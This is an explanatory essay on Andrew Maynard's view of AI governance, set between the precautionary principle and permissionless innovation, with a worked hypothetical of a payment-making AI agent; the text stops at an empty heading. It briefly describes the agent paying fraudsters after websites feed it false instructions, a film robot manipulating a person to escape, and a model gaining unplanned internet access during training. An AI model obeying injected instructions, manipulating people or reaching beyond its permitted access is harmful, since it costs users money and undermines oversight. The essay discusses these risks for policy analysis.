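# Andrew Maynard on AI, between the precautionary principle and permissionless innovation

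## What are the two principles, and who is Andrew Maynard?

Andrew Maynard is a physicist and a professor at Arizona State University (ASU) who studies the risks of new technologies, first nanotechnology and more recently also artificial intelligence. His position on AI lies between two principles that people in technology policy often contrast. Under the precautionary principle, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Under permissionless innovation, people may develop and release new technology without prior approval, and society deals with problems as they appear. Maynard thinks neither principle is enough for AI. He argues for responsible innovation, for regulation that can keep pace with the technology, and for his own approach, which he calls "risk innovation".

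Both principles have looser and stricter versions, and much of the argument over them depends on which version a writer has in mind, so the wording of the original texts matters.

### The precautionary principle

In June 1992, governments at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro proclaimed the 27 principles of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Principle 15 directs states to apply "the precautionary approach" widely, according to their capabilities. When serious or irreversible damage threatens, states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. According to GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, a commentary on the text, this codified the approach at the global level for the first time.

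Principle 15 states the weak form of precaution, that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. A government can still decline to act because the damage would be minor or reversible, or because the measure costs more than it is worth. The text also doesn't settle who must prove what. Principle 17 of the same declaration requires an environmental impact assessment before a project starts where significant harm is likely, but it doesn't stop the national authority from approving the project after an unfavorable assessment.

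The strong form of the precautionary principle goes back to a meeting at the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin, dated 23–25 January 1998 in the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which links science with the public interest, convened the 32 participants, who included treaty negotiators, activists and scientists from the United States, Canada and Europe. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt, and that when damage occurs, the victims have the hard job of proving what caused it.

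Their statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens harm to health or the environment. It drops both of Rio's qualifiers, that the harm be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective. It applies to corporations, scientists and private individuals as well as governments, and to "all human endeavors". Unlike Rio, it also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

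The Wingspread statement doesn't go quite as far as "no release until safety is shown", which is how critics usually sum up the strong form. Its "precautionary measures" could mean a warning label or a monitoring scheme, and it doesn't specify how much proof is enough. It also calls for an open and democratic process that considers the full range of alternatives, including no action. The organisers went further in their introduction, where they wrote that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". When nobody yet knows a product's effects, requiring a company to vouch for its harmlessness amounts to a ban, at least temporarily.

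The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* places precaution between removing an excuse for inaction and imposing a ban. It describes a regulator with today's scientific knowledge who must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. The regulator could well refuse because steam power leads to global warming, but that would also mean refusing industrialisation and the way out of general scarcity. Nobody in the early 1800s could have estimated the probability of either outcome. The OECD proposes options between yes and no, such as allowing the engine with periodic reviews of its effects, or running small pilots and revising the rules as results arrive. It concedes that governments often apply the principle differently. In energy policy, they have invoked it for decisions that arguably owed more to politics and existing fears than to this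 kind of evaluation.

### Permissionless innovation

The opposing rule, permissionless innovation, has no founding document. Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, wrote a book with the phrase in its title, but he admits in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) that he could not find out who used it first. People sometimes credit Grace Hopper, the computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral who remarked that it is easier to ask forgiveness than to get permission. But she does not appear to have used the phrase "permissionless innovation", and she may not have been thinking of regulation.

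Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) defines the term as the idea that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted ...". Under this principle, society can address problems later, if any develop, and should restrict an invention in advance only when someone makes a compelling case that it will bring serious harm to society.

Thierer's main evidence is the internet. In a 1982 handbook, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that it was illegal to use ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, for commercial profit. The US government opened the network to commerce in the early 1990s, and in 1997 the Clinton administration declared that the private sector should lead its development. Online shops, search engines and social networks followed, built without anyone's permission. Thierer draws a lesson about opportunity cost, the value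 of what people give up when they choose one option over another. While something is banned, nobody gets its benefits, so the officials who keep the ban in place never see what people are missing. This is a fair point about bans, but a weaker argument for a general rule, because he picked the internet after it had succeeded.

Thierer's exception for serious harm clearly covers uranium and bazookas, which governments restrict without waiting for accidents. For harder cases, he writes in his book that a light version of precaution may be justified when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He also says regulators should do a benefit-cost analysis, comparing the harm a restriction would prevent with the benefits people would lose.

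The list reads as though a harm must meet all five criteria. Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) gives nearly the same list, but with an "or" in it and with direct threats to life and limb at the end. Hardly anything short of a weapon would qualify if a harm had to meet every criterion, but a great many ordinary products would if one were enough, since most accidents are both tangible and immediate. Thierer plainly means the exception to be narrow, because he puts autonomous weapons inside it and the vast majority of AI products outside it. But he doesn't say how many of the criteria a harm must meet, so anyone who wants to apply his rule has to decide.

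To invoke the exception, the people who want a restriction have to make a case for it, but they don't have to show that anyone has already been harmed. The rule leaves courts, product recalls and consumer protection in place, and Thierer says that most defenders of the idea use the phrase as shorthand for something like "don't rush to regulate".

Maynard is less careful in describing the precautionary principle. His book calls it the belief that innovations should wait until their developers can prove that they will do no harm to anyone, or to cultural norms or traditions. Neither Rio nor Wingspread mentions norms or traditions, and Rio does not require developers to prove anything. He is fairer in the 2017 essay, where he grants that precaution comes in many versions and that neither camp has an agreed definition of "technological harm". The lack of a definition is a problem for both camps,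 since both principles depend on what counts as harm.

### Defaults and the burden of proof

A policy default is what the law allows before there is evidence of harm or safety. Thierer compares it to a traffic light. Under strong precaution, the light starts red, and the developer must produce evidence of safety to turn it green. Under permissionless innovation, it starts green, and anyone who wants it red must produce evidence of harm. Weak precaution sets no starting colour and only requires regulators who see a serious threat not to wait for certainty before acting.

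The default matters because there is little evidence about a new technology, so whoever has the burden of proof usually loses. If there were plenty of evidence, the default would hardly matter, since both sides would soon reach the same answer.

A hypothetical company wants to sell an AI agent, a program that acts on its user's behalf. The agent can book flights and pay bills from the user's linked bank account. The company has tested it on a few hundred of its own staff, who reported some wrong purchases and got refunds. Nobody knows yet how the agent behaves when a dishonest website feeds it false instructions.

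Under permissionless innovation, the company can start selling tomorrow without any agency's approval, though the law on fraud and contracts still applies. An agency that wants to delay the release has to justify doing so, and on the stricter reading of Thierer's list its case is weak, because a refund reverses the loss and no single loss is a catastrophe. Suppose the agent sends $4,000 of one customer's savings to a fake travel site. The customer can sue or complain, the company has good reason to fix the fault, and the agent stays on sale in the meantime. A regulator who wants to restrict the agent now has one real case as evidence, but must still show that a restriction would do more good than harm.

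Under strong precaution, the company must show before release that the agent will not lose people's money in this way. The staff trial does not show this, so the agent stays off the market until better tests do. If the company then releases the agent and the $4,000 still disappears, its proof has failed. The company is responsible for the loss and must withdraw the agent until it can prove that the repair works.

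Weak precaution comes from environmental policy, and applying it to consumer finance is a stretch, but the same reasoning holds. The company does not have to prove anything, but if the regulator thinks the agent could empty accounts on a large scale, it cannot justify doing nothing on the grounds that this has never happened. It should take the low-cost measures available before release, such as a daily spending limit or a confirmation step for large payments. If the first loss leads to a dispute over whether the agent went wrong or the customer gave it a careless instruction, the regulator can tighten the limit before the dispute is settled.

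None of these rules prevents a refund, but they differ on who bears the losses that come from uncertainty. Under strong precaution, the company bears them, along with people who could have used a perfectly good agent months earlier. Permissionless innovation leaves them to early customers, and everyone else learns from what those customers lost.

### Maynard's career

Maynard worked on measuring airborne particles before he turned to these questions. He took a physics degree at Birmingham and then a doctorate at Cambridge, which he finished in 1992 with a thesis on how to collect and analyse ultrafine aerosol particles, which are very small particles suspended in air. Maynard's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) shows that he then moved into occupational safety. He spent more than seven years at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, where he came to head the exposure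 control section. In 2000 he moved to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the US government's research institute in the same field, and later led its aerosols research team.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, was then moving out of the laboratory, and people who handled the new materials could breathe them in. In 2004, Maynard and colleagues published a study of how carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, get into the air during handling. His most cited paper came four years later. In this pilot study, Poland and colleagues, including Maynard, put carbon nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice and found damage like that from asbestos. The result was a warning that fell well short of proof that the material injures people, and the two principles lead to different decisions on that kind of evidence.

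From 2005 to 2010, Maynard was chief science advisor to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington. He worked as much on policy as on science there, and testified at US House of Representatives hearings in 2006, 2007 and 2008. The first two hearings were about research into nanotechnology's environmental and safety impacts, and the third was about a bill to amend the federal nanotechnology programme. He then ran the Risk Science Center at the University of Michigan until 2015.

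Maynard broadened his work at Arizona State University, which he joined that year. His university profile page, *Andrew Maynard*, describes the Risk Innovation Lab, which he directs, as a group that looks for new ways to understand and act on risk. The lab believes current ways of handling risk fall far short of what is needed for new technologies such as gene editing, autonomous vehicles and cloud-based AI. Between 2017 and 2019 he also sat on a World Economic Forum council on agile governance.

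Since 2022 he has directed ASU's Future of Being Human initiative, which concerns what it means to be human as technology changes people's lives. He has written a newsletter of the same name since 2023, and it has more than 4,700 subscribers. ASU's Thunderbird School of Global Management now lists him as professor of advanced technology transitions, his own term for the process of a society adopting a powerful and disruptive technology.

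A growing share of this work concerns AI. At a Washington seminar covered in ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024), Maynard called for a new framework for managing risk and innovation as AI advances. In the subtitle of *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, published in the Future of Being Human newsletter, he asks what might go wrong when people "prize the guardrails of responsibility off" AI and other new technologies.

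## Why does Maynard think neither principle is enough?

Maynard's main objection to permissionless innovation is that people tend to notice the harm from a new technology too late to undo it. He has argued this since his years in nanotechnology. His case against the precautionary principle is much less developed. He seldom criticises it by name, and some of what he has signed is openly precautionary. He comes closest to a general argument against it when he claims that nobody can stop AI, so society has to steer it.

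### What he took from nanotechnology

At a Washington event in 2006, Maynard opened a jar of calcium powder that contained nanoparticles, releasing a puff of powder, and asked the audience whether it was safe to breathe in. According to Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy, money* (2006), he then held up a face cream containing buckyballs, hollow molecules of 60 carbon atoms, and asked whether it was safe to put on your face. He said he didn't know and nobody else did either. He wanted the US government to draw up a research strategy to find out.

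Companies were selling such products anyway. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, where Maynard then worked, kept a public inventory that listed 212 consumer products in March 2006 and 1,317 five years later. The inventory did not record how much the companies made or sold, so regulators had little idea how much of the material was in use. These figures come from *Nanotechnology*, a chapter by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues in a 2013 European Environment Agency (EEA) volume. The chapter grew out of a 2008 paper in *Nature Nanotechnology*. Steffen Foss Hansen is the first author of both, so neither gives Maynard's view alone.

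The group compared nanotechnology with 12 lessons that the EEA had drawn in 2001 from 14 case studies. In cases such as asbestos and mad cow disease, officials or companies had missed or ignored early signs of danger. Many of the lessons suit either principle. For example, a supporter of permissionless innovation can agree that regulators should be independent of industry, or that claimed benefits deserve as much scrutiny as claimed risks.

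The twelfth lesson is plainly precautionary. It is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting to reduce potential harm once there are reasonable grounds for concern. This is close to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration but has a lower threshold, since the potential harm need not be serious or irreversible. The first lesson, on responding to ignorance as well as to known risks, also tends toward precaution, because following it means acting on dangers that nobody has identified yet. So does the seventh, on comparing a technology with the alternatives, which is also a requirement in the Wingspread statement.

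Hansen and colleagues thought governments were already paralysed. In 1990, researchers had reported that particles of titanium dioxide and aluminium oxide 20 to 30 nanometres wide inflamed the lungs of rats far more than larger particles did. Two decades later, many governments were still asking for more information instead of acting. Old legal categories made it easier not to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency held in 2007 that a nanomaterial was legally new only if it had a unique molecular identity. Size and shape did not count, although both can change what a particle does in the body. A company could therefore make a familiar chemical in a new size or shape without it legally counting as a new chemical.

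The early warnings came largely from studies of rats and mice, and Thierer could fairly answer that this evidence falls short of the compelling case he asks for before a restriction. Hansen and colleagues thought it was enough to act on. They approved of European rules that made companies supply safety data for cosmetics and biocides, because in theory a company could not sell its product without proper data. In the traffic light comparison, the light under these rules starts red, and the developer has to turn it green by supplying the data.

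Their chapter also has some of the best material against strong precaution, although they don't use it that way. They cite an estimate that single-walled carbon nanotubes could come in up to 50,000 varieties, depending on structure, length, coating, manufacture and purification, and each might behave differently in the body. One of the animal studies they describe took 90 days. If a regulator required one such study for every variety, a hundred laboratories, each running one study at a time, would need more than 120 years. Many varieties may never reach the market, but the calculation shows why requiring proof of safety case by case is so demanding.

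Hansen and colleagues doubted that case-by-case assessment was the right approach and suggested criteria for identifying materials of higher concern. The mouse study that Maynard worked on with Poland shows how such criteria might work. Only the long nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage, and the short ones produced no significant inflammation. A ban on all nanotubes would have included the short ones, while a rule of waiting for human victims would have delayed action on the long ones until people had been harmed.

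### The Luddite award

On 21 December 2015, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American technology-policy think tank, nominated Elon Musk for its Luddite Award, which it gives to the year's worst "innovation killers". ITIF also named Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. All three had warned about the dangers of AI. On the same day, Musk's company SpaceX launched a rocket and landed it safely.

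Maynard replied two days later with an essay called "If Elon Musk is a Luddite, count me in!", which Phys.org reprinted as *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite* (2015). He agreed with ITIF that innovation drives growth and prosperity, but objected that it confused caution with smashing machines. He pointed to the EEA's cases, including asbestos, and argued that new technologies make such mistakes more likely because AI, robotics and connected devices affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee. He wrote that a complex system is likely to look great "right up to the moment it fails".

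ITIF's position was milder than its award suggested. ITIF (2016) quotes its president, Rob Atkinson, as calling Musk "the antithesis of a Luddite" who nevertheless gave the Luddites aid and comfort. Atkinson did not object to calls for safe and responsible AI, but said the problem was a tone that scares people. So he and Maynard disagreed mainly about whether frightening talk does more harm than good, and neither offered evidence on that.

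Maynard returned to the subject in a May 2023 article for The Conversation. He explained that the original Luddites were skilled users of the textile technology of their time, and that they objected to wealthy industrialists robbing them of their way of life, not to technology itself. This history changes what "Luddite" should mean as an insult. The weavers were complaining about who gained and who lost, and the later success of the machines does not answer that complaint.

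Maynard also criticized Musk in the 2015 essay. After warning about AI, Musk had just helped to launch OpenAI, in the hope that AI would develop more responsibly if more people took part. Maynard called this a novel approach that in effect sped up the technology Musk feared. Musk still believed, he wrote, that the answer to technology innovation is "more technology innovation". Maynard thought the founders had chosen a remedy that also added to the risk, and that they should have asked harder questions first. He did not show that the plan would fail. A safety-minded laboratory might do better work than its competitors, and someone who expects AI to arrive anyway has a reason to want such a laboratory to exist.

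### The case for wide release

In *Films from the Future* (2018), a book about technology in science-fiction films, Maynard devotes chapter 8 to AI, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and the film *Ex Machina*. In the film, the head of a technology company builds a humanlike robot at his remote estate, where no colleague or regulator can question what he is doing. The robot manipulates a visitor into helping it escape, and its maker dies. In the next chapter, Maynard uses *Transcendence*, in which radicals attack AI researchers, to discuss Luddism. The two films show the extremes he wants to avoid, an inventor who answers to nobody and opponents willing to destroy the work. Because the films are fiction, they are not evidence of how likely either extreme is.

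In 2025 he wrote about the inventors again in "AI and the lure of permissionless innovation". The essay's listing on the Future of Being Human site names Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI. Hoffman had just published *Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* with the technology journalist Greg Beato, and in the essay Maynard asks what could possibly go wrong.

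In *The Techo-Humanist Compass*, which reproduces the book's introduction, Hoffman recalls that the printing press, the power loom, the telephone and the car all met with scepticism, and sometimes violence, before they became ordinary parts of life. In the copy of the introduction from Porchlight Books, he and Beato list fears about AI that run from mass unemployment to human extinction. They also acknowledge the objection that this time is different because AI can already simulate core aspects of human intelligence.

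They answer that AI becomes safer through use. Shortform's *PDF Summary:Superagency* summarizes the argument that when a company releases a system gradually and watches it carefully, problems surface quickly and the company can fix them before they become widespread. The main example is ChatGPT. Early versions gave false information and responded badly to some prompts, and on this account only large-scale, real-world use could have revealed those faults. If that is right, a long ban before release would leave people with a less safe product, because its makers would be guessing about the faults that matter.

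This argument has considerable merit, because no laboratory test covers everything that millions of people will type into a chatbot. But it depends on companies limiting their own releases, "gradually" and "carefully", and permissionless innovation doesn't require them to. Shortform adds that the internet's lightly regulated growth also led to extensive online surveillance, so a lack of rules doesn't automatically produce services that are good for their users. The historical examples are also selective. The printing press and the car are on the list because they became what Hoffman calls "mainstays of modern living", a criterion that excludes asbestos. The power loom is on the list too, but Maynard says its opponents had a different complaint.

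Hoffman would presumably reply to Maynard's complaint about lost guardrails that he wants better ones, which companies build as they learn. Maynard's 2015 criticism of OpenAI largely applies here too, since Hoffman and Beato also offer more innovation as the remedy for the risks of innovation. That is a reason to be suspicious of their argument, but it doesn't refute it, because software companies do fix faults by releasing new versions. To answer them, Maynard needs to show that some harms will happen before companies can fix the faults that cause them.

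### Whether harms can outrun repairs

Maynard made that argument in 2023, when he claimed that AI's harms may arrive faster than society can innovate its way out of them.

Learning from use works only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the product, then devises a repair and gets it to users before the damage is large or permanent. This was easy with ChatGPT's false answers, since users could spot many of them within minutes and one company could update the system for everyone. Harm from asbestos is hard to notice in time, because the cancers it causes appear decades after people breathe it in. With nanoparticles, the repair may be the difficult step. Hansen and colleagues point out that once buckyballs or nanotubes have escaped into the environment, finding and recovering them is practically impossible.

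AI adds the possibility that a harm spreads too fast to correct. If the hypothetical agent sends $4,000 of a customer's savings to a fake travel site once, the company refunds the money and repairs the fault. But if criminals copy the trick and the total number of victims doubles every day from a single one, after a week there are 128 victims, who have lost about half a million dollars. After three weeks there are about two million, if the company has that many customers, and the losses exceed $8 billion. Learning by release therefore carries little risk for a company that can repair the fault in a week, but is ruinous for one that needs three weeks.

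This is a better objection to permissionless innovation than the general one that new things are risky. Thierer's exception for serious harm does not fully answer it, because he wants a compelling case before anyone restricts the technology. When a harm spreads this quickly, the evidence for that case appears only as the harm is happening.

The strength of the objection depends on how fast society responds, and events in 2026 offer some evidence. John Palfrey (2026) wrote in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, a blog post of 13 September, that bills on AI were pending in US state legislatures, in Congress and around the world, but that very little had changed. A single company can move much faster. OpenAI, for example, halted its most advanced training a week later, after a model had gained limited access to the internet. But OpenAI had found that problem inside its own systems, where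 it could stop the training. When a harm has already reached millions of users, the slower parts of society have to deal with it.

Maynard says only that harms "may" come too fast, which is hard to deny. That claim is enough to show that fixing problems after release is unsafe as a rule for all AI. But a regulator can't use it to decide which products to hold back, and Hoffman and Beato may well be right about an ordinary chatbot or a translation tool.

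### Whether anyone can stop AI

Maynard also argued in 2023 that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change how society works, can be steered but not stopped. If so, a precautionary rule that blocks it until developers prove it safe is useless, because somebody will ignore the rule.

Read literally, the claim is too strong. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October, the company paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access. A leading developer can therefore stop work on its most capable models when it wants to, at least for eleven days.

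Two short pauses at one firm don't show that every firm could stop, or that any firm could stop for long. Each firm has a reason to wait for the others to stop first. Hoffman has made a similar point about countries. *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI* (Goldman, 2025) reports his view, given in an interview, that the Chinese company DeepSeek proves why the United States must stay ahead. The closest thing to a joint commitment came on 12 September 2026, when the leaders of three of the biggest AI firms seemed to agree that it was time to moderate the pace, which is still a good deal less than stopping. Palfrey welcomed their statements but took them with "a very big grain of salt" because the companies have a long record of charging ahead.

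The September pause also fits Maynard's claim in one respect, since OpenAI stopped to change how it trains its models and then carried on. But if he accepts that stopping can be a way of steering, his contrast between the two is weaker, and a supporter of precaution could ask for more such pauses, with a regulator deciding when they end.

"Cannot" also covers two claims. One is that a halt is technically impossible, which is false as long as the most advanced training happens at a few known companies. The other is that governments and companies will never agree to one. That was a reasonable forecast in 2023, but it depends partly on what people believe, because lawmakers who are sure that nobody can stop AI won't try.

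### How far he rejects precaution

Maynard backed a halt for another technology. In the Luddite essay he quotes the organisers of a 2015 summit on human gene editing, who said it would be irresponsible to go ahead with clinical changes to the human germline, the DNA that people pass on to their children, until the safety issues had been resolved and society broadly agreed. This is strong precaution in almost every respect, because it forbids the use by default and requires both safety first and public consent. Maynard called the organisers "responsible scientists", though ITIF's logic would make them neo-Luddites.

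The nanotechnology chapter supports the same conclusion. Hansen and colleagues say most countries had kept their old rules for new materials partly because of a general lack of reliance on the precautionary principle. They wanted strategies that were precautionary "yet socially and economically responsive", so they supported precaution but had reservations about how to apply it. The hostile definition of the principle, which mentions cultural norms and traditions, comes from Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation*, not from Maynard.

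Maynard objects to strict precaution mostly because he thinks highly of what technology can do. In 2015 he wrote of unparalleled opportunities to fight disease and reduce inequality, and he uses the new tools himself. After trying OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches sources and writes reports, he wondered in the Future of Being Human newsletter when scholarship done without AI would start to look like an anachronism. Someone who expects benefits that large will see every year of delay as a loss, as Thierer does.

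Maynard's reasons for calling precaution inadequate apply to the strong form, mainly when someone proposes it for a whole technology that is already spreading. They don't apply to the weak form, because a regulator could fully follow Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration without stopping AI or giving up its benefits.

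## What does he propose instead, and can it keep pace with AI?

Maynard's alternative to both principles is to look for problems earlier and more widely than developers usually do. Since 2015, he has worked on his own method for doing this, called risk innovation. By his Washington seminar on AI in December 2023, he was combining it with responsible innovation, which British scholars had set out ten years earlier, and with a call for regulation that can keep pace with AI. Risk innovation is the most detailed part of the proposal, but it is a tool for companies, so it can't replace a regulator.

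### Risk innovation

Maynard introduced the approach in "Why we need risk innovation" (*Nature Nanotechnology*, 2015). *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his slides for the seminar, repeats the article's definition of risk as a threat to existing or future value, with value "broadly and multiply defined".

Ordinary risk assessment deals with injuries, pollution and financial loss. Maynard (2016), in *Thinking innovatively about the risks of technology innovation*, adds threats to lifestyle, professional standing, deeply held beliefs and a sense of identity. His reason is largely practical. People fight for these things, so a developer who ignores them may see a technically sound product fail. He also draws an analogy with business, where an innovation creates value that somebody will pay for, and describes a risk as a threat to value that somebody will invest in protecting.

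This analogy leaves out people who value something greatly but may lack the money or influence to protect it. A company that looks only for opponents who can hurt it will overlook them. *The Ethical and Responsible Development and Application of Advanced Brain Machine Interfaces*, which applies risk innovation to devices that link brains to computers, partly addresses this problem by having innovators ask "risk to whom or what?" and look beyond their own enterprise.

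Since future value counts too, delay can also be a risk. A World Economic Forum (2016) article on the approach makes this point with autonomous vehicles. A regulator can therefore list the lost benefits that worry Thierer alongside the injuries that worried the Wingspread participants. But the method has no rule for weighing one against the other, which is what a regulator most needs when deciding whether to stop a technology or allow it.

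Maynard gives special attention to orphan risks, which go unaddressed because they are complex and fit no existing procedure. Arizona State University's *Why risk innovation is critical to the futures we aspire to* (2020) describes them as hard to quantify and easy to ignore. His group lists 18, drawn from problems that technology start-ups struggle with.

| Family | Orphan risks |
|---|---|
| Social and ethical factors | Ethics, worldview, perception, privacy, social justice and equity, social trends |
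| Unintended consequences of emerging technologies | Intergenerational impacts, loss of agency, product lifecycle, black swan events, co-opted technology, health and environment |
| Organisations and systems | Organisational values and culture, reputation and trust, standards, bad actors, geopolitics, governance and regulation |

Black swan events are rare surprises. Co-opted technology is technology people use for purposes its makers did not intend, and bad actors are organisations that give a whole technology a bad name. The categories overlap (privacy is surely also a matter of ethics), so the list works better as a memory aid than as a measurement tool.

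A company applies all this with the Risk Innovation Planner, a two-page worksheet that takes an hour or two:

1. The company writes down three things of value to each of four groups: itself, its investors, its customers and the community. It then picks the two or three most important to work on over the next few months.
2. It circles the orphan risks that could threaten them, and describes how.
3. It chooses a few actions for the next quarter, each small enough to finish in two to four weeks, and writes down what it will do, why and how.

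At the end of the quarter, the company reviews which actions were worth the effort and starts again. Maynard's group designed the Planner for founders with little time, so the suggested actions are small, such as talking to a customer, reading a book or drafting a policy.

In an article for Brink News, Maynard wrote that people must learn to "fail fast and fail forward" with emergent risks. He added that developers should anticipate problems and respond to them early in development, which distinguishes his advice from permissionless innovation, although the phrase sounds similar. He wants developers to find more of the faults before release, rather than relying on users to find them as Hoffman and Beato do.

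### An illustration with a personal AI agent

The hypothetical company that sells an agent for booking flights and paying bills can show what these steps add. This illustration is not Maynard's.

An ordinary safety test checks whether the agent makes mistakes. Suppose the company sends the agent to 100 websites containing false instructions, and it pays a fraudster on six of them. The engineers fix the fault and repeat the test, and this time the agent makes no wrong payments. This testing is valuable, and no worksheet could replace it.

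The company then fills in the Planner. The company's customers value their money, their privacy and making their own choices. The community includes local hotels that depend on travellers finding them. The company needs banks to keep giving the agent access to customers' accounts. One of the method's cards, given in Arizona State University's *Orphan risks* (2020), has a question about how changing rules and norms on personal data could affect the business. That question points to six orphan risks, including privacy, reputation and trust, and loss of agency.

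When the staff consider privacy, they realise that the agent keeps a record of every trip, so a controlling husband who shares the account could follow his wife's movements. When they consider loss of agency, they notice that the agent nearly always books large hotel chains, because their websites are the easiest for it to read. Each booking is correct, but after a year many customers have stopped comparing hotels and local hotels have lost business. The agent would pass the safety test in both cases, because it did what its user asked.

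Agents are especially prone to this kind of problem. As Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) explains, a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it some freedom in how to pursue that goal. A user who asks an agent to book a room, for example, sees the booking but not the choices behind it.

The company decides that over the next month it will hide travel records from other people on the account and interview ten customers about how they choose hotels. These steps are sensible and inexpensive, but the Planner has no rule for when a risk is bad enough to delay the release. The company could circle "loss of agency", write a blog post about it (one of the worksheet's examples of an action) and start selling the next day. The Planner also lists governance and regulation among the threats to value, so a company would treat a new law protecting its customers as a threat.

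Maynard's newsletter article *A new framework for guiding AI agent oversight*, from Arizona State University, presents a paper on how to govern and regulate AI agents as they become more common and powerful. Regulators need this kind of work more than another worksheet for companies, because the Planner leaves the decision to release with the company.

### The evidence of use

Until recently, most users of risk innovation were individual companies, especially start-ups. In the main study of the method, *Successfully Bridging Innovation and Application*, Maynard, Oye and Scragg (2024) applied it to ATP-Bio, a US research centre that develops ways to preserve cells, tissues and whole organs for longer. A heart that stays usable for days would help patients, but it could also disrupt a transplant system built around short deadlines. Conventional risk assessment easily misses that kind of side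 effect.

The group held three 90-minute workshops, on food systems, human health and biodiversity. It invited 18 of the centre's 36 partner organisations, which included companies, non-profits, government agencies and museums. Sixteen sent a total of 17 people, and each workshop had between four and eight participants. They spent 15 minutes listing what enterprises, investors, customers and communities value, with 73 suggestions to draw on. After an explanation of the orphan risks, they had another 15 minutes to match risks to values.

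The researchers counted how often participants named each risk and scaled the counts from 1 to 10 within each workshop. Five risks scored at least 5 in all three workshops: ethics, perception, black swan events, governance and regulation, and reputation and trust. Ten risks scored above 5 in the health workshop but only three did in the food workshop. The researchers took this as a sign that people should not treat biopreservation as a single technology. But with so few people in each workshop, a couple of talkative or hurried participants could have produced much of that difference.

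Maynard and colleagues called the method "highly effective in providing insights", but they also said the study could not prove any positive impact. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the same people would have named the same risks in an ordinary 90-minute discussion. The researchers also did not check whether any partner later changed a product. The most serious gap is that the method is meant to take in everyone's idea of value, but the workshops included only the centre's partners, who had to guess what customers and communities value.

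There appears to be no comparable test on AI. The workshop leaders used a short AI case study to explain the method, and Maynard's seminar slides list the values at stake for a hypothetical AI company governed by a non-profit. Its investors want financial returns, its customers want reliable tools, and the company wants both growth and high safety standards. This is a good example because those aims can easily conflict, but it does not show that the method would help such a company choose between them.

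### Responsible innovation and agile regulation

Responsible innovation starts earlier than the Planner, with the question of whether and why to build something. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave it four dimensions in 2013. Anticipation means thinking through possible effects, including unintended ones. Reflexivity means that innovators examine their own assumptions and purposes. Inclusion means that they involve the public and the people a technology will affect, and responsiveness means that they change course based on what they learn.

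For the agent company, anticipation might mean working out what would happen to local hotels if a million people used the agent. Reflexivity would mean managers asking why they assume that customers want to make fewer choices. Inclusion would give hotel owners and domestic-abuse charities a say before the design is final. Responsiveness is the most demanding because the company would have to change the product in response to what it learned, and it could hold every workshop without doing so.

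Anticipation is particularly hard with software that others build on. Bryce, Leach and colleagues (2022) studied how the founding texts of responsible innovation deal with "metatechnologies", core information technologies that support many others and greatly widen what people can do. They found that the texts included such examples, though some only briefly, and argued that responsible innovation can steer digital technology only if it takes account of how that technology is changing. A large AI model fits their description, since its developer cannot foresee everything that thousands of other companies will make with it.

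At the 2023 seminar, Maynard said there was a gap between responsible innovation and what policymakers call "responsible AI". The usual principles of responsible AI, such as fairness, transparency and privacy, have more to do with how a finished system should behave than with who decides what to build. According to ASU News, he also complained that computer scientists had played an outsized role in AI without adequately understanding the social consequences.

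He made the same complaint with Sean Dudley in a 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology* on what people working on AI can learn from nanotechnology, an earlier advanced technology transition. In *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, their article about the commentary for general readers of The Conversation, they recommend engaging "early and often" with people who lack technical knowledge but understand what a technology may do to them. Their model is the US nanotechnology programme, which a 2003 law committed to broad participation. With AI, they wrote, the White House had mainly consulted company chiefs and the Senate had preferred technical experts. They also warned that the early days of a transition set its course for decades.

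This account of nanotechnology is more positive than the 2013 chapter Maynard wrote with Hansen, in which governments kept asking for more information instead of acting. Both may be true. Nanotechnology had plenty of consultation and rather little new regulation, and the industry did well. If so, the lesson for AI is weaker than Maynard and Dudley suggest, because wide consultation does not by itself produce rules.

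Agile regulation is supposed to provide the rules. As ASU News reports the idea, it would work at the speed of innovation in each sector and take in lessons as the technology changes. That is the right aim for something that changes every few months, but the description leaves out most of what a legislator would have to write down, including which agency may change a rule, what evidence is enough to change it, and whether companies must hand that evidence over. It also doesn't settle the policy default. Even if officials revise a rule every three months, they still have to decide whether the agent may be on sale before the first revision.

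### The objection of speed

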